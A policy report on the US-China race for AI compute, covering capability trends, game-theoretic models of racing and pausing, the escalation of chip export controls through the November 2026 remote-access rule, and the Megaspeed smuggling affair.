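*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, found that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models manage tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. AI can help most with coding and optimisation, which make up a large part of AI research and where the models usually match or beat the people METR tested. The models are worse at deciding what is worth doing. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

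Faster progress at one stage of research may also not lead to faster gains in the finished model. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but capabilities have not accelerated to match. Researchers disagree about why.

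If the leader alone had accelerated, the lag should have grown by now. Suppose the leader was seven months ahead in October 2025 and then doubled its rate of progress while the follower's stayed the same. By October 2026 the follower would be nine and a half months behind. Public measurements of the lag in 2026 range from four to eight months. Perhaps Chinese developers have sped up too, since they also use AI to write code, or perhaps some of the leader's extra progress is hidden in unreleased models. A growing lead is plausible, but the public data do not yet show one.

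Compute could come to affect research speed more strongly, because when AI does the research, the labour in Tadepalli's formula also runs on chips. If labour and experiments both grow in proportion to compute, the exponents add up to one, and a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research up to 3.5 times as fast instead of 1.8 times. Diminishing returns from running many AI researchers at once would reduce this gain, but the change would still favour whoever has more chips.

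### Catching up, overtaking and serving users

A lab that is behind needs less compute to repeat the leader's results, but this advantage shrinks as it catches up. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a seven-month-old result takes 2.8 times less compute to repeat than it first did, while a two-month-old one takes only 1.35 times less. To overtake, a Chinese lab would have to make its own discoveries and use compute on failed experiments as well as successful ones. Matching a top lab's compute would let it do so, but the leader would still start with more knowledge of what works at large scale.

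A state effort has one advantage over a commercial lab: it doesn't have to use compute to serve the public. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference. With half of China's compute and a sixfold national gap, the state effort would have 42% of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2026. If it used all of that for research and OpenAI still used half, it would have 84% of OpenAI's research compute. If its utilisation were 25%, compared with 40% at OpenAI, the figure would fall to about 52%. Either figure is much better than a comparison of whole fleets suggests, and probably enough to train models close to the frontier.

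But training one excellent model does not give a country enough chips to use it widely. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 48 billion active parameters, like Meituan's LongCat-2.0, could generate about 10¹⁵ tokens with 10²⁶ FLOP. If 100 million people each had AI agents that generated 100,000 tokens a day, they would use up that compute in 104 days. In practice it would run out sooner, because chips rarely come close to their rated speed when generating text. This demand continues and grows after the training run ends.

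Better hardware and software help the capacity to run AI agents grow faster than raw compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. China may gain less from these improvements than the United States because many of its new chips have slow memory.

The shortage would affect research too, because a lab's own AI agents are among the heaviest users of its compute. Mowshowitz quotes a rough guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies apply something like 10,000 times more compute to their models than ordinary users can. Two labs with identical models but unequal compute would therefore have very different numbers of AI agents doing research.

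## Does the side that is behind try harder or give up?

A Chinese national effort would probably start behind the top American lab and stay behind for some time. A government in that position might try harder or settle for second place. Its choice depends partly on how much second place is worth and partly on what it thinks the leader intends.

### Fear and ambition look alike

Many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade, whatever the British intended.

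Compute could start a similar spiral even if neither government wants dominance. American officials might restrict chips to stop China from gaining a military advantage. Chinese officials might see the restrictions as an attempt to hold their country down, and pool the chips they have. The Americans might then take the pooling as proof of hostile plans.

The two sides could avoid much of this conflict if each knew the other's motives. Reassurance would not work if one of them wanted dominance, because it would treat every concession as an opportunity. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, so behaviour alone rarely reveals the motive. He also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but cannot both be safe. If each feels secure only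 with the larger army, no agreement can satisfy both. Anthropic's call for an American lead of 12 to 24 months creates the same difficulty, since China cannot have such a lead too.

According to *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI chips are hard to tell apart, because the same cluster can find software bugs for engineers to fix or for spies to exploit, and it looks the same from outside.

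Jervis compares two games that people often confuse. In the Stag Hunt, every hunter would most like to hunt a stag together, but one who doubts the others will chase a rabbit instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, so in a single round both cheat. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is closer to the Stag Hunt. They reason that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it would make war and loss of control more likely, so states that want to survive should prefer mutual restraint. But this argument applies only to governments that take those dangers seriously, and there is little evidence that Beijing does.

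### Why a distant follower may drop out

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, showed that a tiny head start can be enough to drive a rival out of a patent race. It assumes that the winner takes the whole prize and that two firms would both expect to lose money if neither ever quit. The firm that started first is the first to reach the point where it can expect a profit from continuing even against a rival, and after that it will never stop. The follower can foresee this, so it does better not to start, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

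The follower stays in the race only if it has some way to leap ahead. In one version of the model, each firm learns of its rival's progress after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader reacts. In each period, a firm can do nothing, take one step at low cost, or take two steps at more than twice that cost. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 0.5 and two steps cost 2. If each firm needs one more step, both take two. If the leader needs one step and the follower needs two, the follower gives up 70% of the time and takes two steps otherwise, while the leader takes two steps 60% of the time. The follower wins only about 6% of these races. If the follower needs three steps, it gives up at once.

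Effort peaks when the rivals are level. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that both competitors work harder as the gap narrows and that the leader works harder than the follower. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

The most discouraging result for a country in China's position comes from the 1983 model with delayed information, in which a more valuable patent prolongs the fight between close rivals but does not bring a follower two or more steps behind back into the race. So believing that AI will decide national power is not enough to justify pooling chips. The government also needs some prospect of getting ahead, and pooling half of China's compute would not provide one. Beijing would have to hope for a better method, progress that the leader failed to notice, or stolen model weights.

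Unlike a firm in a patent race, however, a country can benefit a great deal from coming second. A model that is eight months old can still run factories and help doctors. This may be why China invests heavily in AI without concentrating its chips to try to catch up quickly.

### A contest in which controls raise the follower's costs

Another kind of model rewards effort even from a weak competitor. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Suppose the follower exerts effort x at a cost of c per unit, the leader exerts effort y at a cost of 1 per unit, and winning is worth S to the follower. The follower's expected gain is

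S × x/(x + y) − c × x.

It adds effort until another unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

S × y/(x + y)² = c.

The leader makes the same calculation with its own stakes and costs. If both sides have stakes of V and unit costs of 1, each exerts effort of V/4. The table shows what happens if export controls triple the follower's cost.

| Case | Follower's effort | Leader's effort | Follower's chance |
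|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs and stakes | V/4 | V/4 | 1/2 |
| Follower's cost triples | V/16 | 3V/16 | 1/4 |
| Follower's cost and stakes triple | V/4 | V/4 | 1/2 |
| Follower's cost triples, and so do both sides' stakes | 3V/16 | 9V/16 | 1/4 |

If export controls only triple the follower's costs, they work as policymakers would hope. The follower cuts its effort by three-quarters, and the leader also reduces its effort a little. But the follower may also see from the controls how much harm a hostile leader could do, and decide that losing would be worse than it had thought. If its stakes triple too, its effort and its chance of winning return to their original levels, though that effort now costs three times as much. If its stakes only double, its effort recovers to 0.16V and its chance of winning to 40%.

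The last row may be more realistic, since talk of a decisive race alarms both governments. The follower then tries three times as hard as it would with higher costs alone, but its chance of winning stays at one in four because the leader's effort also triples.

The weakest assumption is that the follower, here China, can increase its effort as much as it likes if it pays the higher price. Chinese factories can make only a limited number of chips in 2027, however much Beijing offers. While that limit holds, China cannot get many more chips even if the stakes rise, so it will spend more on chip factories, smuggling and more efficient methods instead. Export controls are therefore likely to limit China's effort more in the next year or two than after new factories open.

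### Cutting corners to keep up

A follower can also speed up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the AI. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

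Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
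| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages depend on the choice of μ and are not forecasts, but comparing them shows what affects the risk. Enmity makes a disaster more likely. So does knowledge of relative capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. In these examples, having fewer teams lowers the risk, which seems to favour merging labs into national efforts. But if a merger turned five moderately hostile teams into two bitterly hostile ones, the risk with full information would stay at 67%.

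Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that knowledge has a more mixed effect in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, which counteracts the danger that close rivals will compete harder. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit and gives two states a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The damage from a catastrophe is C times as large as the benefit of a safe victory.

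Suppose the winner takes everything and a small lead matters a great deal. If the two states are evenly matched, the formulas predict a race whenever C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause too, and above 8.9 it will pause regardless.

The results change if one state is ahead, with an 88% chance of winning when both race or both pause. The leader will pause on its own once C exceeds about 1.4, but the follower will not pause until C reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, because racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. So the follower may be harder to persuade to pause, even if both states fear a catastrophe equally.

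Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, safety institutes in Western countries and polls of Americans, so it is of little use for judging the Chinese government's views. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

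*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) predicts more caution from some states that are behind. If such a state is not very capable, or if the rivalry is only moderately hostile, it does not use a risky technology until it catches up.

These models treat the race as a single choice or a short series of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader can slow down while the follower races to catch up, after which both keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

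The follower never gives up in this pattern because development costs nothing and every improvement raises its profits. A country short of chips faces much higher costs, but like this follower, and unlike the loser of a winner-takes-all patent race, it benefits from progress even if it doesn't win. The leader's role is harder to imagine in practice, because an American president would have to let China catch up.

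Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models for a while, because cheating goes unpunished for longer. Knowing a rival's progress therefore helps enforce restraint, although it makes a one-off race more dangerous.

### Rival firms and unknown finish lines

Most of these models treat each country as one player, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are close competitors and would have reason to develop AI as fast as they can even if China dropped out. Chinese companies and provinces also compete with one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which participants acted out an AI race. Some races developed between companies, others between companies with state backing, and others directly between states. A two-player model cannot show how one kind of race turns into another.

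The firms in the 1983 model with delayed information also know how many steps remain, but nobody knows how far AI is from the point where a lead would become permanent, or whether such a point exists. This uncertainty could keep a follower in the race, since it cannot be sure it has lost. But it also makes a sprint hard to time. About nine months of a top lab's growth would match the gain from pooling, so if Beijing pooled its chips two years too early, it would disrupt its companies for little benefit.

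### Racing against a misjudged rival

A state may also be wrong about who is ahead. In the late 1950s the United States led the Soviet Union in long-range nuclear missiles, but many Americans believed the Soviets were overtaking them. Fear of this supposed "missile gap" helped build support for a larger American missile force. Jervis notes that domestic politics made American misperceptions of the Soviet programme worse. At first glance, these misperceptions and exaggerated Soviet fears produced the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

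Even with access to archives, historians have trouble separating fear from ambition in the Cuban missile crisis. Research that Jervis cites indicates that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West Berlin. That looks aggressive, but he seems to have wanted the pressure largely to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany and to support the East German government, both of which look like defensive aims.

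Similar mistakes are possible with AI. The high estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China is more than five times the low one, and neither government can easily see the other's unreleased models. China's $295 billion plan could easily have looked like a sudden response to American progress. If Washington mistook such a plan for a secret national project, it might speed up its own programme and give Beijing a reason to start such a project.

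Planners can also go wrong by leaving out an option. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building, but omitted the case in which neither country built. An analyst who asks only whether the United States or China should win the race similarly leaves out the option that neither country races.

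Governments can also make the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders, partly because of how they thought the First World War had begun, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances that they could satisfy. Neither the country that is ahead nor the one that is behind can therefore safely assume that the other's intentions are harmless.

A state can wait longer for better evidence when a mistake would do it less harm. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. The United States now has about six times as much compute as China, so it can more safely wait before treating a rumour of a Chinese national project as fact.

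## How have export controls and the answers to them escalated?

Since October 2022 the United States has repeatedly widened its controls on AI chips, with a few reversals in 2025 and early 2026. China has responded by restricting mineral exports and steering its companies towards domestic chips. The table lists the main steps. China's moves did not always answer the chip rule in the same row, because the two governments were also fighting over tariffs.

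| Date | US step | China's moves around then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips | Complains to the World Trade Organization; bars the American memory maker Micron from key infrastructure (May 2023); requires licences to export gallium and germanium (August 2023) |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Requires licences to export some kinds of graphite |
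| December 2024 | Adds HBM, more chip-making equipment and 140 organisations | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
| January 2025 | Makes foundries check their customers; announces worldwide licensing of AI chips | Protests |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for Nvidia's H20 | Requires licences to export seven rare earths, in answer to tariffs |
| May to August 2025 | Drops the worldwide scheme; agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Questions Nvidia about the H20's security and discourages purchases |
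| September to November 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, then suspends the extension | Widens its rare-earth controls, then suspends the wider controls and the 2024 minerals ban |
| January 2026 | Begins to review H200 sales case by case | Restricts imports, later allows a limited number |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access and sales to five more countries; blacklists Megaspeed | Threatens countermeasures |

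### How each rule led to the next

The first two rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. Nvidia could design around the limits on purchases. In 2022 BIS restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and based the limits on calculating speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly but reads its memory faster than an H100, so it runs trained models well.

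In December 2024 BIS placed new controls on HBM, a component of AI chips, and on chip-making equipment and related software (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), also covered more goods that foreign factories make with American technology. On the same day BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its blacklist of organisations that need a licence to buy American goods (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024). By then Chinese firms had stockpiled enough foreign HBM to last until about 2026, which delayed much of the rule's effect.

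Manufacturing abroad left another gap in the controls, since TSMC had reportedly made dies for Huawei's AI chips. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how foundries and packaging firms should check their customers. The bureau also published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Trump administration dropped in May without enforcing it. But Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of new rules that tightened controls from Biden's last weeks into Trump's first months.

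China's strongest reply has been its control of minerals. It refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips, radar and electric motors. That control seems to have restrained Washington. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the Commerce Department added nobody to the Entity List. It held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One was CXMT, the memory maker that Huawei largely depends on for Chinese HBM. If the fear of losing rare earths kept CXMT off the list, Beijing's mineral controls may have helped Chinese chipmakers more than some of its subsidies did.

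Beijing tightened its own limits on chip imports when Washington relaxed its export controls. After the United States agreed to license the H20 again in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. Later that year Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. It also restricted the faster H200, allowing small numbers for training and reserving inference for Chinese chips.

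China also restricts exports of its own AI technology. In August 2020, two years before the first American rule in the table, it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed permission to sell TikTok with its algorithm. In January 2026, Chinese officials began to examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with export law. The limits on advanced models that Beijing was reportedly considering this summer would go further, because Chinese labs publish many of their best models for anyone to download.

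### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule that now matters most in a press release dated 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November. Nanos and colleagues give the 19th as the date of issue, but that is the date of publication.

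Renting chips to Chinese companies had been legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not consider it an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works around that opinion by controlling the chips instead of the service. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

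Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / (1,000 × 16) = 750 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than a year to repeat the training run of Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a unified whole, so if a Chinese company tried to stay below the threshold by splitting a training run across many small rentals, the sites would probably count as one. Even for work that sites can do independently, Chinese firms would need more than 1,300 separate sites to replace the million or more H100-equivalents they were renting.

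The rule has large gaps. BIS will review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, so a friendlier administration could allow a great deal of renting without changing the text. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social-media users, need no licence. This exemption should help ByteDance, but it will be hard to police because the same chips can also train language models. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal open to challenge.

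The rule also requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Exporters that use the exclusion for American buyers must report their shipments. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against governments that tolerate evasion.

The third part concerns foreign foundries, which since January 2025 have had to presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre AI chips unless a customer can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways designers from restricted countries could show this. TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments of 16- and 14-nanometre chips to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). These processes are about a decade old,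 and the designers also use them for chips in phones, televisions and cars. Some designers may move their orders to SMIC. That would leave SMIC less capacity for Huawei's AI chips at first, but it would also give SMIC money and customers it might otherwise never have had.

Suppliers reacted before BIS had refused any licences under the new rule. Nanos and colleagues report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. According to Kok and colleagues, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

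### The Megaspeed affair

The rule came out during a Washington scandal over chip smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese games business, had been a large customer of Nvidia. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a chronology in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

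American newspapers, however, reported that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and mentioned a senior official, according to 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*. The joint statement was meant to correct inaccurate reports, but it does not mention the lawyer or date the handover to the Justice Department, so it does not rule out a pause.

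Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November at the board's request, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. Trump also intervened with Nvidia's board on Huang's behalf, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Hours later Commerce announced that it was blacklisting Megaspeed, *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported. By then Nvidia had refused to sell to the company for 17 months.

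The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS will by default refuse licences for exports to them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had taken place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would block sales of AI chips, because BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to foreign-made goods. BIS replied that its existing rules cover those chips.

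Congress then questioned Huang for more than 11 hours in private on 1 December and in public two days later. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the Nvidia chief said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information. Nvidia has created a board committee on export controls and the post of chief compliance officer. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that, at the public hearing, the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December.

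The affair revived interest in several bills. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location verification. The MATCH Act aims to make allies follow American controls on chip-making equipment. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* predicted that all three, whose supporters include OpenAI, would become part of the annual defence bill. The House also passed a Remote Access Security Act in January. If it became law, restrictions on renting chips would be harder to undo than under a rule, which a later commerce secretary could withdraw. On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if officials confirm that some of the most advanced chips have reached China, Tao reports.

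### Beijing's response so far

China's first response was to protest. On 17 November the Foreign Ministry called the remote-access rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted but also asked for talks. Neither ministry specified a measure, perhaps because Xi and Trump were to meet within days, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*.

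China can act faster. On 5 August it answered American restrictions on cotton, drones and robots by tightening controls on drone parts for the United States, putting seven American organisations on a countermeasures list and opening a security investigation into imported printers and copiers (Global Times, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*, 2026). No comparable package seems to have followed the November rule by early December. Beijing may be waiting to see how many licences BIS grants, or it may be holding back its mineral controls to respond to the bills in Congress.

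### The case for strict controls and the case against

Supporters of strict controls expect AI to build its own successors soon, so they want China to be short of chips now. They also argue, according to Rhodium Group, that the United States can risk slowing its own most dangerous work only if China slows down too. Controls would also directly weaken a Chinese national project by leaving Beijing fewer chips to pool.

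Jensen Huang and other opponents reply that export controls force Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which makes Huawei stronger. They argue that if Chinese companies kept buying or renting American chips, China would remain dependent on them and Washington could threaten to cut it off in a crisis. Huang told the Senate that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

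Much of the disagreement is about timing. Controls reduce China's compute immediately, while any extra Chinese chip factories take years to build. Someone who expects the decisive period to come before 2029 could support controls even while accepting that they speed up China's self-reliance. A Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American parts should worry people more if they expect AI's effects to build up over 15 years.

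### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls of 2022. It created a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for domestic production. Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019. The controls may have strengthened this ambition. The second national fund, in 2019, was 47% larger than the first, and the third, in 2024, was 69% larger than the second. If the third fund had also grown by 47%, it would have had 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion. The difference, about $6 billion, is a very rough measure of the extra effort after 2022. The second fund is an imperfect baseline because it followed American action against ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019.

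Export controls probably changed the behavior of private companies more than that of the state. Before 2022, a company such as Baidu had little reason to buy a slower chip with unfamiliar software. In August 2023, two months before the second American rule, Baidu reportedly ordered 1,600 Ascend 910Bs. But that month the press also reported that Baidu and three other Chinese companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly for delivery in 2024. In early 2025, when limits on the H20 were expected, Chinese firms reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s within three months. After each rule, companies first bought as many of the best legal Nvidia chips as they could and used domestic chips as insurance.

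The November rule has left Chinese buyers with fewer American chips to buy, and they cannot easily replace them with Chinese ones. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. More orders will help Huawei pay for expansion but will produce few extra chips in 2027.

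The return of the H20 and the licences for the H200 did not weaken China's push for domestic chips, contrary to the argument that sales give Washington leverage by keeping China dependent. Beijing discouraged purchases and kept about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. It may always have intended to replace Nvidia when it could, or the earlier bans may have taught it not to rely on an American supplier. Either way, Washington can no longer keep China dependent just by offering to sell. Chinese companies would still gladly buy, so dependence would return if Beijing let them.

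Renting gives the United States more leverage than selling, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer but cannot take back a chip it has sold. Opponents of strict controls therefore have a better argument for licensed renting than for selling H200s. However, Washington can use this leverage only once, because Chinese companies that suddenly lost their compute would do everything they could to avoid renting it again.

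### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese developers have complained for years that they lack chips. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer that chip bans were a bigger problem than money. But in May 2025, a month after the H20 ban, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. On 18 November 2026, Lau said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", and Tencent warned that the next generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres.

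These statements are fairly good evidence, because executives have little to gain from telling shareholders that a product will be late. But the statements could also be an excuse for a weak model. The contrast between Lau's two statements suggests that stockpiles can hide the effect of a control for a year or more.

A chip shortage can also encourage better methods, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan have shown. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao expect this pattern to continue, with domestic chips used more for running models while the gap at the frontier persists. But American labs can copy most published methods and use them with many more chips, so better methods make up for only part of a shortage.

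Strict export controls have never been properly tested, because enforcement has been weak. By one estimate, smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute. Chinese success since 2022 therefore does not prove that strict controls would fail. Leaky controls may be the worst policy for the United States, because they give Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry while leaving Chinese labs enough American chips to stay close. In the contest model, leaky controls raise the follower's stakes more than its costs. Smuggling also takes customers away from Huawei, so better enforcement would leave China with less compute but give Huawei more buyers.

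### Would controls push Beijing towards pooling?

Export controls have led China to concentrate its chipmaking but not yet, at least in public, to pool its AI chips. It is too early to tell whether the November rule will change that, and some of its likely effects would encourage pooling while others would discourage it.

The ban on renting hardly reduces what a national project could use, because Beijing could never requisition servers in Malaysia. On the estimates above, China will have about 3.7 million H100-equivalents inside the country at the end of 2026, and its companies were renting another 1 to 1.6 million abroad. Losing the rented chips would raise the share within Beijing's reach from 70–79% to 100%, but the number within reach would stay the same. Companies would then depend entirely on those chips and would suffer more if the state took them. Blocking smuggled chips or foreign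 HBM would reduce the number of chips a national project could use.

Scarcity may also concentrate compute without any order from the state. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, the analyst who described the waiting times, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centres at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. If the start-ups ran short of compute, some might accept a merger or a place in a state project that they would have refused a year ago. China could then end up with fewer, larger labs even if its leaders never decided to race.

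### What nobody can separate

The first American rule came out on 7 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later. Demand for AI chips then rose everywhere, and any Chinese government would have wanted more domestic production. Investment in Huawei's chips after 2022 therefore reflects the controls, the AI boom and a Chinese policy that was already eight years old. No comparable country had the boom and the policy without the controls, so the effect of the controls is hard to isolate. China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without an American embargo, so it might have pursued AI chips nearly as hard without the controls.

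The shortage of compute also has more than one cause. Beijing caused part of it by choosing not to let in the 600,000 H200s, which would have added about a sixth to the compute inside China and might have left Tencent and Alibaba less worried in November. But Beijing might have chosen differently if Washington had not banned, licensed and restricted Nvidia's chips in turn over the previous four years, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay in Chinese models each government caused.

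## What else might the side that is behind do, and can the race be slowed?

A government that cannot catch up by pooling its chips can instead steal the leader's models, sabotage the leader's projects, threaten the leader's chip supply, or try to negotiate a slower race.

### Theft, retaliation and shows of force

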